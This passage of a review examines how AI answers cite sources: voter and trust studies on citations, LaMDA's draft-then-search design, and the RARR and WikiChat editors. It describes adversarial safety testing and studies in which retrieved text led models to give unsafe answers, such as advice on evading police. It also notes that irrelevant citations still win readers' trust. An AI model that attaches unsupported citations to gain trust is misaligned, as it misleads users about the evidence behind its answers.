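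The researchers also tested two systems that could find sources after writing an answer. In the first, GPT-4 answered from memory and a Google service looked for supporting passages. Citations fully supported 43.4% of the sentences that needed support, a measure called recall. The second was Google's Gemini, tested in August and September 2024 with a feature that double-checks its answers. Its recall was 15.0%. Raters found Gemini's answers about as useful as the entailed ones, which had more than five times the recall, so an answer can be much better sourced without being less useful.

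The entailed answers required ten drafts, a rewrite and a separate step to match citations to sentences. Worledge and colleagues suggest that cost and delay may explain why a commercial product falls short. They recommend staying closer to the sources when mistakes are serious and people need to check often, and allowing more synthesis elsewhere. This fits their survey of 200 people, who preferred search engines to chatbots that don't give citations for high-stakes questions, but preferred the chatbots for research with less at stake.

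### Readers reward citations, including irrelevant ones

All of this concerns the text of an answer. Visible citations have a separate effect, and it is mostly positive. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 from people who asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous search assistants and picked the one they preferred. To estimate how much citations affected the votes, the researchers added a term to the usual formula for preferences:

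$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta d)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $d$ is the difference in the number of citations on a normalized scale, and $\beta$ is the weight that best fits the votes. The fitted weight was 0.209. If two models are equally strong, a one-unit lead in citations raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. Answer length had a larger weight, 0.334.

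For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters rewarded them almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The "irrelevant" category includes cases where the page is on a related subject or the claim goes slightly beyond its source, which a casual reader could easily overlook.

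These are correlations, and people may have liked something else about the answers with more citations, such as their length. Voters also tended to prefer answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media, and to reject ones that cited Wikipedia. After reading some of the rejected answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the encyclopedia articles were too broad for the question or too out of date for questions about news.

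They also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search in an ordinary chat setting, with citations hidden. Voters preferred the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, with 245 ties. The version with search did better on factual questions and slightly worse on tasks such as editing text. Overall, search didn't make the model noticeably worse to talk to, even when voters couldn't see its citations. This result is more relevant to modern assistants than the results for the four search engines of 2023, although it covers only one model.

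Experiments can separate the effect of a citation from the quality of the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and each participant saw zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to pages from a Google search for the answer, and others saw citations to random pages found for earlier questions.

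Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so having a source seems to matter more to readers than the number of sources. After adjusting for demographics, a relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points, and replacing it with a random one lowered trust by 0.27.

That leaves answers with random citations only about 0.13 points above answers with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the ratings vary so much that the estimate has a margin of error of at least 0.2 points. The real margin is probably wider, because the analysis treats ten answers from one person as if they came from ten people.

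Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%) by moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. They trusted these answers less than the ones they didn't check, probably because doubt makes people check. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one with no citation (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference). But their trust in the chatbot's later answers didn't fall.

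*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides better evidence on false citations. The researchers showed answers from Google's AI search to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. The answers covered nine subjects, including gun control, vaccines and inflation. The researchers randomized whether the answers had reference links and whether those links were valid or were broken, invented or otherwise wrong. Since the text stayed the same, any difference between the groups had to come from the links.

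Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid links had as much effect as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree. But the increase in trust was significant on only three of the nine subjects (inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI). The other six included vaccines and healthcare. People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the answers, so links can encourage some checking as well as unearned trust.

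Work from 2026 fits this pattern but doesn't replicate either experiment. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, people rarely checked references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4.0, even for systems with less accurate references. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes research in which Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when it didn't. Some of them may have found what they needed in the summary, but fewer people reached the original pages.

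### Copying against synthesis, appearance against support

The first trade-off is between staying close to the sources and condensing and combining them for the reader. It concerns the wording of the answer, so it applies even when readers see no citations. Developers can reduce it by choosing the evidence first and then having the model condense and combine it, but readers will still take longer to check the result than to check a quotation.

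The second conflict is between showing citations and supporting claims, and it comes from how people judge answers. A reward model trained on votes like those in *Search Arena* would learn the voters' preference for irrelevant citations, which are easier to find than supporting ones. Hiding the citations from raters who judge usefulness prevents irrelevant citations from influencing them. OpenAI removed the references from answers by WebGPT, its early web-browsing model, before comparing the answers with ones from Reddit. Someone still has to check the citations separately, or training won't reward the model for getting them right.

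Product design could also help readers do some of the checking. People hover over citations more than they click them, but the participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues saw only a web address when they hovered. A short quotation in the same place could show whether the page supports the claim, whereas an address can at most reveal that the page is about the wrong subject.

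## LaMDA: drafting a reply and then checking it against sources

LaMDA drafts a reply and then looks for sources. Google first trained it to write replies that people find good and safe, and to pick the best of several drafts. In a second stage, it learned to look up the facts in its draft and rewrite the draft with a link. *LaMDA* claims that this order adds sources without undoing the first stage's gains in quality and safety. The published scores are consistent with that claim, but the experiment can't show that the order preserved the gains. The second stage also removed fewer unsupported claims than the main figure suggests.

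### Labels for quality and safety

To collect training data on quality, Google had crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) chat with LaMDA about any topic for 14 to 30 turns. Five other crowdworkers then judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and a reply received a label if at least three of them said it applied. A reply had to be sensible to count as specific, and specific to count as interesting, so a surprising reply that made no sense received none of the labels.

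The second and third labels each make up for a weakness in the one before. A program that always replies "I don't know" to questions and "Ok" to everything else gets 70% for sensibleness, so Google also measures specificity. Telling someone to throw a ball by picking it up and throwing it is sensible and specific but unhelpful, so there is a third label. Google also told raters to mark a reply as not sensible if anything in it seemed factually wrong, so the quality score already rewards some accuracy.

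Participants held another 8,000 conversations to provide safety data. In some they chatted naturally, and in others they raised sensitive topics or tried to provoke the model into breaking its safety rules. Three raters checked each reply, which counted as safe if, for each rule, at least two of them found no violation. The rules cover risks of harm, unfair treatment of groups and harmful misinformation, and they also rule out medical and financial advice. In one published conversation, LaMDA looks up Ford's share price and then refuses, under repeated pressure, to say whether the user should buy.

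### One model as writer and judge

LaMDA rates its own drafts. Google turned each label into a line of text containing the conversation, the reply, the name of the quality and a rating of 1 or 0, and trained the model to predict only the rating. To score a new draft, the system adds the name of a quality after the draft and uses the probability the model assigns to the desired rating. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and the draft, and only a few tokens remain.

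The system samples several drafts and discards any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

$$3P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

and picks the highest. Suppose a user says they love Eurovision and three drafts pass the safety filter. The probabilities here are invented.

| Draft | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
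| "Me too." | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.98 |
| "Me too. I love Eurovision songs." | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 3.95 |
| "I once came last in it, dressed as a lighthouse." | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 3.55 |

The system chooses the second draft. With equal weights it would choose the third, by 2.35 to 2.05, so the triple weight on sensibleness makes it choose a safe remark over a risky joke. Google's researchers say only that this weighting worked well for all of their measures.

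The LaMDA researchers also used the model's ratings to filter its training data. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training set, kept the best 800,000 and trained the model further on those. The first stage therefore improves both the drafts and the choice among them, and the published results don't separate the two effects.

### Which claims need a source

For the second stage, crowdworkers corrected LaMDA's statements in conversations about factual topics, either as they chatted or by reading through earlier dialogues. They asked three questions about each statement:

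1. Does it contain a claim that might need an outside source?
2. Is the claim about anything other than the persona that LaMDA has made up?
3. Does it go beyond common sense?

If any answer was no, they marked the statement as good and moved on. If all three were yes, they researched the claim and could rewrite the statement. When they used a page from the open web, Google asked them to add its URL, either at the end of the message or as a link on particular words.

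These rules exempt greetings, opinions and jokes, but the third question is a weak point because a popular misconception is easy to mistake for common sense.

The raters who later tested LaMDA followed different instructions. They counted a reply as making a factual claim if they were unsure or if it contained any URL. They then searched for the facts themselves, and failed any reply whose link didn't open. A high groundedness score therefore means that the facts held up when a rater searched for them, but not necessarily that the page LaMDA linked to contained them.

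### How the model searches and rewrites

Google gave LaMDA three tools: a calculator, a translator and a search system. The model sends one line of text to all three, and each returns a list of results, which is empty if the tool can't parse the text. For example, the calculator returns 7856 for "135+7721", and the search system returns a short entry with Rafael Nadal's age for "How old is Rafael Nadal?" The search system can also return snippets from web pages, with their URLs.

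Each turn of the conversation goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a draft reply, as it learned to do in the first stage.
2. It reads the conversation and the draft, then writes either a search query or a reply to the user. The first word of its output tells the system which of the two it is.
3. If it is a query, the tools run it and the system adds a result to what the model has read so far.
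4. The model writes another query or a final reply. An upper limit, four queries in the published example, stops it from searching forever.

If the draft gives Nadal's age as 31 and the search result gives 35, the model should rewrite the sentence with 35. It learned to do this from 40,000 turns in which crowdworkers wrote the queries and corrections, plus 9,000 turns in which they marked the model's own queries and corrections as right or wrong. It has no hand-written rules for when to search or what to search for.

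### Rosalie Gascoigne and Miró

In the main worked example, a Google researcher asks LaMDA what it thinks of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft reply is that they're great, that LaMDA prefers her later work, and that she was one of the artists who inspired Miró. The last claim can't be right, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

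The model then searches for "Miró and Gascoigne". The first result is a snippet from an Australian gallery's website about how Gascoigne came to art late in life, and it doesn't mention Miró. The model repeats the query and gets the second-ranked snippet, from the same page, which says that she practised avant-garde ikebana, or Japanese flower arrangement, before she took up sculpture. The final reply calls the course of her life inspiring, asks whether the user knew about the flower arranging and links to the gallery's page.

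The rewrite keeps the friendly tone and the "did you know", and replaces a false claim with one that the snippet supports. But nothing in the search results contradicted the claim about Miró. The model dropped it because the results didn't support it, and it could just as easily drop a true claim that the search missed. The rewrite also answers the question less well, because the researcher asked about the sculptures and the final reply is about the sculptor's life.

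LaMDA can also cite sources while playing an unusual character. In another demonstration, Google had it play Mount Everest by opening the conversation with a greeting from the mountain. When the user asked how old Edmund Hillary was when he climbed it, LaMDA said he was 33 "when he first reached the top of me in 1953!" and linked to Wikipedia. Crowdworkers judged 91% of LaMDA's messages as Everest to be in character and 65% to be helpful, compared with 85% and 18% for the model before any fine-tuning. However, this comparison measures the combined effect of both stages of fine-tuning, and about 30% of the fine-tuned model's replies as Everest still contained facts that couldn't be traced to a known source.

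### The case for drafting first

Google's researchers contrast their method with the one in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021). The dialogue model in that paper, built at Facebook, turns the conversation into a search query, reads five of the resulting pages along with the conversation, and only then writes a reply. According to *LaMDA*, adding information to an existing reply makes it possible to train for groundedness without losing the gains in safety or quality from earlier training.

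The reasoning seems to be that a model that has already written a good draft only has to learn to correct it, while a model that writes from search results has to learn a new way of writing and may start to copy the pages or become less conversational. RARR later used the same order to add sources to text from any model.

Komeili and colleagues found evidence for the worry about copying. They added a second training task, reproducing the source sentences that a human had picked out, and varied its share of the training. When that share was 50%, the overlap between the model's replies and the source sentences rose from 6.9 to 8.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the overlap with what a human had actually said in the conversation fell from 17.9 to 14.2. They suggest that this drop reflects a loss of conversational ability.

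But the model that people tested did well without this extra task. Crowdworkers held nearly 100 conversations with it and nearly 100 with a version that had no search.

| Share of replies rated as | Without search | With search first |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Consistent | 66.5% | 76.1% |
| Knowledgeable | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Factually incorrect | 7.1% | 5.3% |

With about 750 replies per model, the drop in factual errors could be due to chance, but the rise in engagingness from searching first is too large for that. Raters judged SeeKeR, a later search-first model described in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (2022), more knowledgeable than several other dialogue models, with no significant difference in engagingness. So there is little sign that searching first reduces conversational quality. Komeili and colleagues didn't measure safety.

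### What happened to quality and safety

The best test of Google's claim is to compare the scores of the largest model, with 137 billion parameters, before and after the second stage, which are in the appendix of *LaMDA*. Informativeness is the share of all replies that make a supported claim about the external world, so unlike groundedness, it includes small talk in the total.

| | Pre-trained only | After stage one | After stage two | Change in stage two | Margin of error |
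|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 | −0.5 | ±1.9 |
| Specificity | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 | +1.9 | ±3.0 |
| Interestingness | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 | +2.5 | ±3.1 |
| Safety | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | +0.6 | ±1.6 |
| Groundedness | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 | +5.3 | ±5.1 |
| Informativeness | 41.3 | 50.5 | 62.3 | +11.8 | ±4.9 |

The last column isn't in the paper. It is an estimate based on the size of the test sets: 1,477 short dialogues for quality, 1,458 turns for safety and 784 turns for groundedness and informativeness. For two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, based on $n_1$ and $n_2$ replies, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

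$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

For sensibleness, the shares are 0.928 and 0.923 and both samples have 1,477 replies, which gives a margin of about 1.9 percentage points. The groundedness samples are smaller than 784 because they include only replies that contain a claim. Both versions of the model replied to the same conversations, so the true margins may be a little narrower. The formula also ignores disagreement among raters.

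None of the changes in quality or safety is larger than its margin of error. The average of the three quality scores rose from 64.4 to 65.7, and the number of unsafe replies on the safety test, which consists of deliberately provocative conversations, fell from about 79 to about 70. These results support the claim that neither quality nor safety was lost, but a test this size could not rule out a drop of two points in sensibleness or one point in safety.

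The rise in informativeness is clearly real. The rise in groundedness only just exceeds its margin and is smaller than the ten points gained in the first stage, before the model could search. That earlier gain may have occurred because raters had marked replies that seemed factually wrong as not sensible.

Model size also affected groundedness. After both stages, the version with 8 billion parameters had a groundedness of 64.6%, lower than the largest model's after the first stage alone. Giving the smaller model a search tool did not make up for the information the largest model had learned in training.

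### More supported claims, but hardly fewer unsupported ones

Groundedness and informativeness count the same supported replies and differ only in the total they divide by. So dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that make a claim:

$$\frac{50.5}{67.9} \approx 74\% \qquad \frac{62.3}{73.2} \approx 85\%$$

LaMDA made factual claims in many more of its replies after the second stage. The same arithmetic gives approximate counts for the 784 test replies.

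| | Pre-trained only | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a claim | 559 | 583 | 667 |
| Claims supported | 324 | 396 | 488 |
| Claims not supported | 235 | 187 | 179 |

The second stage added about 92 replies with supported claims but removed only about eight with unsupported ones. The chance that a reply contained something a rater couldn't confirm fell from 30% to 24% in the first stage, then to 23% in the second, a change well within the margin of error. Groundedness rose from 67.9% to 73.2% in the second stage mostly because the model made more true claims, not because it corrected its mistakes as it does in the Gascoigne example. This helps a user who wants information, but it doesn't make any given reply much less likely to mislead. The totals aren't enough to tell whether the same replies stayed wrong or the model fixed some errors and introduced others.

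Raters had to count any reply with a URL as making a factual claim, which may explain part of the increase in claims. Even a chatty remark with a link attached counted, and it passed if the link worked and nothing looked wrong. If all 84 additional replies were of this kind and all passed, groundedness without them would be about 69%, barely higher than before. That is unlikely, since many of LaMDA's links accompany real facts, but the published figures don't show how much the rule affected the result.

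### What the comparison leaves out

LaMDA's scores show that a model can draft a reply before searching and still have good quality and safety. They don't show that drafting first preserves quality and safety better than searching first, because Google didn't train a version of LaMDA that reads search results before it writes. Komeili and colleagues built models that search first, but comparing them with LaMDA wouldn't settle the question, because they were hundreds of times smaller and different raters scored them on different questions.

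The quality and groundedness scores also come from different conversations. Raters judged quality on openings of one to three turns from an older chatbot benchmark, and groundedness on dialogues about encyclopedia topics. If the model rarely searched during the quality test, its replies and score there would have stayed much the same. The paper doesn't report how often the second stage changed a reply on each test, or how interesting raters found the changed replies, where any harm to the conversation would appear.

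The design also doesn't keep the two kinds of training separate. The same weights handle drafting, judging and searching, and the second stage adjusted the weights that the first had trained. That could have damaged the model's drafts or its safety ratings, though to Google's credit it apparently didn't. But the order of the steps can't be the whole explanation. A stricter test would freeze the drafting model and train a separate one to edit its replies.

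It also isn't clear whether the system checks the final reply for safety. The introduction to *LaMDA* says the system filters candidate replies for safety, then grounds them in outside sources, then ranks them. Google's *LaMDA* blog post describes the filter and the ranking together and covers the search separately. Neither mentions a second safety filter for the rewritten text, although the rewrite can bring in new material from the open web. The safety score after stage two is reassuring because it covers the system with search included, but provocative questions may not lead to many searches.

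Later research makes the safety half of Google's argument more plausible. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia in the prompt. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the paragraphs. For Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and it was 7.9% even when none of the paragraphs contained a harmful answer. In one case, a model turned a passage about how police track vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. An and colleagues suspect that summarizing documents is so unlike the situations in safety training that the training doesn't carry over. The effect isn't inevitable, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below 1% when the paragraphs were harmless.

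*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports a similar decline and attributes it mainly to the presence of retrieved text rather than its amount or accuracy. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled which documents five open models saw and found a more complicated pattern. Unsafe answers were most common when a document contained the harmful information. When the documents were only on the same topic, three models were about as safe as without documents or safer, one was slightly less safe, and one was clearly less safe. All five were safest when the documents were unrelated, so a longer prompt alone isn't enough to cause the problem.

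These experiments give developers a reason to be careful about putting search results in the prompt, but none of them tested whether drafting a reply first avoids the danger. LaMDA also reads search results when it rewrites its draft, so its prompt then contains retrieved text, as in these studies. The draft may prevent that text from making the final reply unsafe, but if the safety filter runs only on the draft, it will miss any unsafe content added in the rewrite.

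### Links that don't support the reply

*LaMDA* reports a "citation accuracy" of 65%. This is the share of replies that include the URL of a source, out of all those that make explicit factual claims, excluding well-known facts such as that horses have four legs. The raters' instructions never ask whether the linked page supports the claim, so a reply about stamps would count even if it linked to a page about coins. The measure therefore differs from the citation precision of later studies, and the share of replies whose links support their claims could be a good deal lower than 65%.

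A user who follows a relevant link still has to find the right passage on the page. For this reason, DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), shows the passage itself.

*LaMDA*'s appendix includes several conversations that go wrong, some with a link and some without. When a user asks who wrote *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the pre-trained model names Douglas Adams and calls him one of the funniest people ever. After both stages of training, the reply is just "Douglas Adams?", which is still correct but less interesting, less confident and unsourced. This is only one example, and the average scores don't show such a decline, but it is the sort of loss that Google claims shouldn't happen.

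One of LaMDA's replies about pickled cucumbers includes a claim that it ferments its own "for a few days to a few hours" and a link to a recipe. The rules for crowdworkers distinguish a persona's remarks from factual claims, but this sentence is both. The user wants to know how long pickling takes, but the answer is an invented personal habit with a nonsensical time range, and the link makes it look like advice from a cookery site.

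Another user asks when Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon. LaMDA replies that he was the first person in space and that there is no evidence he ever landed on the moon, and it links to a history site. The user asks again, and LaMDA does not change its answer. Two questions later, the user asks what Gagarin collected in space, and LaMDA says that he brought back rock samples from the moon. It had already found and cited information that rules this out, but it wrote the new reply without checking it against its earlier ones.

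LaMDA's clearest failure is in arithmetic, even though it has a calculator. It correctly adds 1,736,271 and 284,617,183. The user then asks how many apples are left from 184,624 after giving 18,371 to Ben. The answer is 166,253, but LaMDA gives 164,292, apparently because it failed to turn the word problem into an expression the calculator could read. When the user rewords the question slightly, LaMDA answers that six apples are left and links to a page on a homework-help site, and Google's measure of citation accuracy counts that reply as a success.

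## Adding sources to finished text: RARR, WikiChat and later comparisons

LaMDA learned to revise its drafts from thousands of corrections by crowdworkers. *RARR* describes a Google system that similarly revises text from any language model, but needs only a few written examples. WikiChat, a chatbot from Stanford University, also checks a draft, but it deletes whatever it can't confirm. Both systems increase the share of claims that a source supports while preserving much of the draft's quality. Critics object that a source found afterwards doesn't explain why the model gave its answer, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

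### How RARR works

RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision) takes a finished passage and returns a revised version with an attribution report, a short list of snippets from web pages. Google's PaLM model performs most of the tasks, with a different prompt for each.

1. PaLM reads the passage and writes search questions about everything in it that needs checking. It does this three times, and the system pools the questions.
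2. Google Search returns five pages for each question. The system slides a four-sentence window along each page to get snippets, and a separate model picks the most relevant one.
3. PaLM works out how the passage and the snippet would each answer the question, then decides whether the two answers agree.
4. If they disagree, PaLM picks out the words that need to change and rewrites the passage, changing as little else as possible. If they agree, it leaves the passage alone.
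5. The system rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text.
6. After going through all the snippets, it chooses up to five for the report.

For the last step, the system tries every possible set of up to five snippets and keeps the set $A$ with the highest value of

$$\text{Cover}(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{e \in A} S(q_i, e)$$

where $S(q_i, e)$ is the relevance of snippet $e$ to question $q_i$. A snippet that answers two questions counts towards both, so a short list can cover a long passage. But relevance isn't support, and a relevant snippet may leave part of the claim unconfirmed.

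Searching with questions helps because a search for the claim itself tends to find pages that repeat it. One test passage said that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence found an article that made the same claim, but searching for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article saying that South Carolina had overtaken California.

The agreement check prevents needless edits. Without it, RARR changed one passage's explanation of how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef from ocean currents to ships' ballast water, although the snippet said only that ballast water often spreads marine species.

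### Scoring a revision

The researchers score a revision $y$ of a passage $x$ on attribution and preservation. Attribution is the share of its sentences that pass AIS, the test of whether a source fully supports a statement:

$$\text{Attr}(y, A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in y} \text{AIS}(s, A)$$

Here $n$ is the number of sentences, and AIS is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Preservation is

$$\text{Pres}(x, y) = I(x, y) \times \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x, y)}{\text{length}(x)},\ 0\right)$$

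where $I$ is 1 if a rater finds that the revision completely preserves the intent of the original, and 0 otherwise. Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F1_{AP} = \frac{2 \times \text{Attr} \times \text{Pres}}{\text{Attr} + \text{Pres}}$$

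One example in RARR's prompts is a 170-character passage about the nasal cycle, in which the nostrils alternate in carrying most of the air. According to the passage, they switch "about every 45 minutes" during sleep. RARR's search finds an article that gives an average of two hours, so the edit changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours". That takes seven single-character changes, and 1 − 7/170 is about 0.96. Raters ignore differences in factual detail when they judge intent, so $I$ should be 1 and preservation stays at 0.96. If the sources supported three of the passage's four sentences, attribution would be 0.75 and the overall score about 0.84.

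The corrected sentence might still fail AIS because it is about sleep, and the article's two-hour average isn't specifically for sleep. RARR's check can miss this because it compares answers to the question "How often do your nostrils switch?", which doesn't mention sleep.

Attribution alone would be a bad target, because an editor could score 100% by replacing the passage with any document it had found. The formula also includes preservation, so such a replacement scores close to zero.

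### What RARR keeps and what it fixes

The researchers tested RARR on answers to factual questions, chains of reasoning and replies in factual conversations, using 150 passages for each combination of task and model. The conversations came from QReCC, the collection that Aksitov and colleagues also used. For comparison, they ran LaMDA's search and rewriting steps on the same passages, as if LaMDA had drafted them. They also tested EFEC, an editor that Thorne and Vlachos trained in 2021 to correct claims about Wikipedia topics.

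| Text | Editor | Attribution, before → after | Intent kept | Wording kept | Preservation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA's replies (QReCC) | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7 | 39.4 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 21.3 | 24.8 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 41.5 |
| PaLM's factual answers | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 39.1 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 26.0 | 39.6 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
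| | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| PaLM's reasoning | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0 | 31.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6 | 89.9 | 84.6 | 45.9 |

All figures are percentages. The starting scores differ because LaMDA finds its own evidence, while EFEC used RARR's.

On the dialogue set, RARR more than doubled the share of supported sentences and kept the intent of nearly every reply. But seven in ten sentences still lacked full support. That figure is slightly inflated because sentences such as "I agree" count as unsupported. RARR also tends to keep claims it can't find a source for, some of which are false.

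EFEC scores much higher on attribution, but it lost the intent of six replies in ten. It was trained on single sentences, so it often cuts a passage down to one short sentence, which is easier to support than the full passage.

LaMDA's row is relevant to Google's argument that drafting first protects the quality of the reply. LaMDA wrote these drafts itself, yet its search and rewriting steps fully preserved the intent of only 21.3% of them. So, at least in factual conversations, LaMDA's good quality scores can't come from leaving its drafts mostly intact, because it was often writing a new reply. A new reply can be just as good, and the RARR researchers accept that a dialogue system might reasonably give up some preservation for better attribution. They also point out that LaMDA wasn't designed to preserve text.

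Preservation covers only intent and wording. The raters didn't judge whether the edited replies were interesting or made sense in the conversation, and the researchers didn't measure safety. A reply that keeps 80% of its wording probably keeps most of its tone, even if that tone is insulting.

RARR depends on questions that make sense outside the conversation. With the full method, the automated attribution score for dialogue replies rose from 18.8% to 29.4%. When the researchers searched for each sentence of a reply instead, the score rose only from 19.0% to 19.6%, probably because replies are full of words such as "he" and "it", which are of little use as search terms. RARR barely improved attribution for PaLM's answers to questions from a forum for simple explanations (18.5% to 18.9%). Those answers contain a lot of opinion and few names or dates to look up.

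RARR sometimes makes the text worse. It changed a correct statement that a 1980s police drama aired on NBC because it found a page inviting people to watch the show on MeTV, a channel that runs repeats. In another passage, PaLM had reasoned that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and so can count to five on one hand. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged. Revising this kind of reasoning slightly reduced the number of correct final answers, though revising factual answers made them correct about 5% more often.

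The researchers also edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until sources supported every sentence. They preserved 88% of the text, for an overall score of 93.6, compared with RARR's 57.0 on the full set. Most of the gap is in attribution, so improving the search would probably help more than making the editor change less text.

### WikiChat deletes what it can't confirm

Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *WikiChat*, describe a chatbot that combines both orders. It searches Wikipedia before writing, and it also has a language model draft a reply from memory and then checks the draft. Each turn has seven stages:

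1. The model turns the conversation into a search query and decides whether the user needs recent information. Even a remark such as "I really like Stephen Curry" can trigger a search.
2. It extracts the relevant parts of the passages found and summarizes them as bullet points.
3. It separately writes an ordinary reply from memory.
4. It splits that reply into claims that make sense by themselves, replacing phrases such as "last year" with dates.
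5. It retrieves two passages for each claim and decides whether they support it, refute it or don't settle the matter. Only supported claims survive.
6. It writes a new reply from the surviving claims and the bullet points.
7. It criticizes the reply for relevance, naturalness, repetition and errors about time, then improves it.

If nothing is left, WikiChat says that it isn't sure. RARR would usually leave an unconfirmed claim in place. WikiChat is stricter, but it can also discard true claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

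About a third of the claims in the memory draft fail the check, and in the GPT-4 version only 27% of the claims in the final reply come from the draft. The rest come from the search. But the draft can supply conclusions that no single passage states, such as a judgement about Apple's prospects based on several facts about the company.

Semnani and colleagues tested several chatbots, including Atlas, an older model that searches before it writes, in simulated conversations on 60 topics. Human raters decided whether Wikipedia supported each claim, and GPT-4 scored conversational qualities from 1 to 5.

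| | Claims supported | Relevant | Informative | Natural | Seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiChat with GPT-4 | 97.3% | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4 alone | 66.1% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| WikiChat with LLaMA | 91.1% | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| LLaMA alone | 40.9% | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Atlas | 88.8% | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.8 | |

WikiChat's gain in factual accuracy over GPT-4 depends heavily on the topic. For popular subjects, GPT-4 scored 94.9% and WikiChat 98.8%. For obscure ones the scores were 56.0% and 94.6%, and for recent events 47.5% and 98.5%. The researchers measured accuracy by whether Wikipedia supported each claim, so a true claim by GPT-4 that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as inaccurate.

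WikiChat scored only slightly below GPT-4 on conversational quality, mainly because it was less informative. These scores are somewhat suspect because GPT-4 gave the marks, played the users and was one of the systems tested, and because most marks were close to 5, which left little room for differences. Atlas did much worse, largely because it copied from the passages and gave one-sentence answers when the user wanted detail. That fits the worry that searching first makes a model less conversational, but the result may have more to do with Atlas than with searching first, since WikiChat also takes most of its content from a search and reads well.

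A small study with real users is more convincing. Forty people chatted about a recent topic with either WikiChat or GPT-4, without knowing which. They rated WikiChat 3.8 out of 5 and GPT-4 3.4, a statistically significant difference. Wikipedia supported 97.9% of WikiChat's claims and 42.9% of GPT-4's. Some people praised GPT-4 after conversations full of plausible errors that they hadn't noticed. Five complained that WikiChat was slow, and six that it didn't answer some questions directly, which happened when Wikipedia didn't have the information.

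A draft with four claims needs at least ten model calls, one to check each claim and one for each of the other six stages. At 2023 prices, the GPT-4 version cost 19.6 cents per claim, compared with 0.7 cents for GPT-4 alone. Replies averaged 3.6 claims, so each cost about 70 cents. To reduce the cost, the researchers trained a small LLaMA model to imitate all seven stages. It could run on one local graphics processor and took less than a third of the time, but the share of supported claims fell by six percentage points.

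The evaluation didn't measure citation recall or precision. WikiChat has passages for every claim it checks, so a developer could display them as sources. But the last two stages rewrite everything, so someone would have to confirm that each passage still matched its sentence.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

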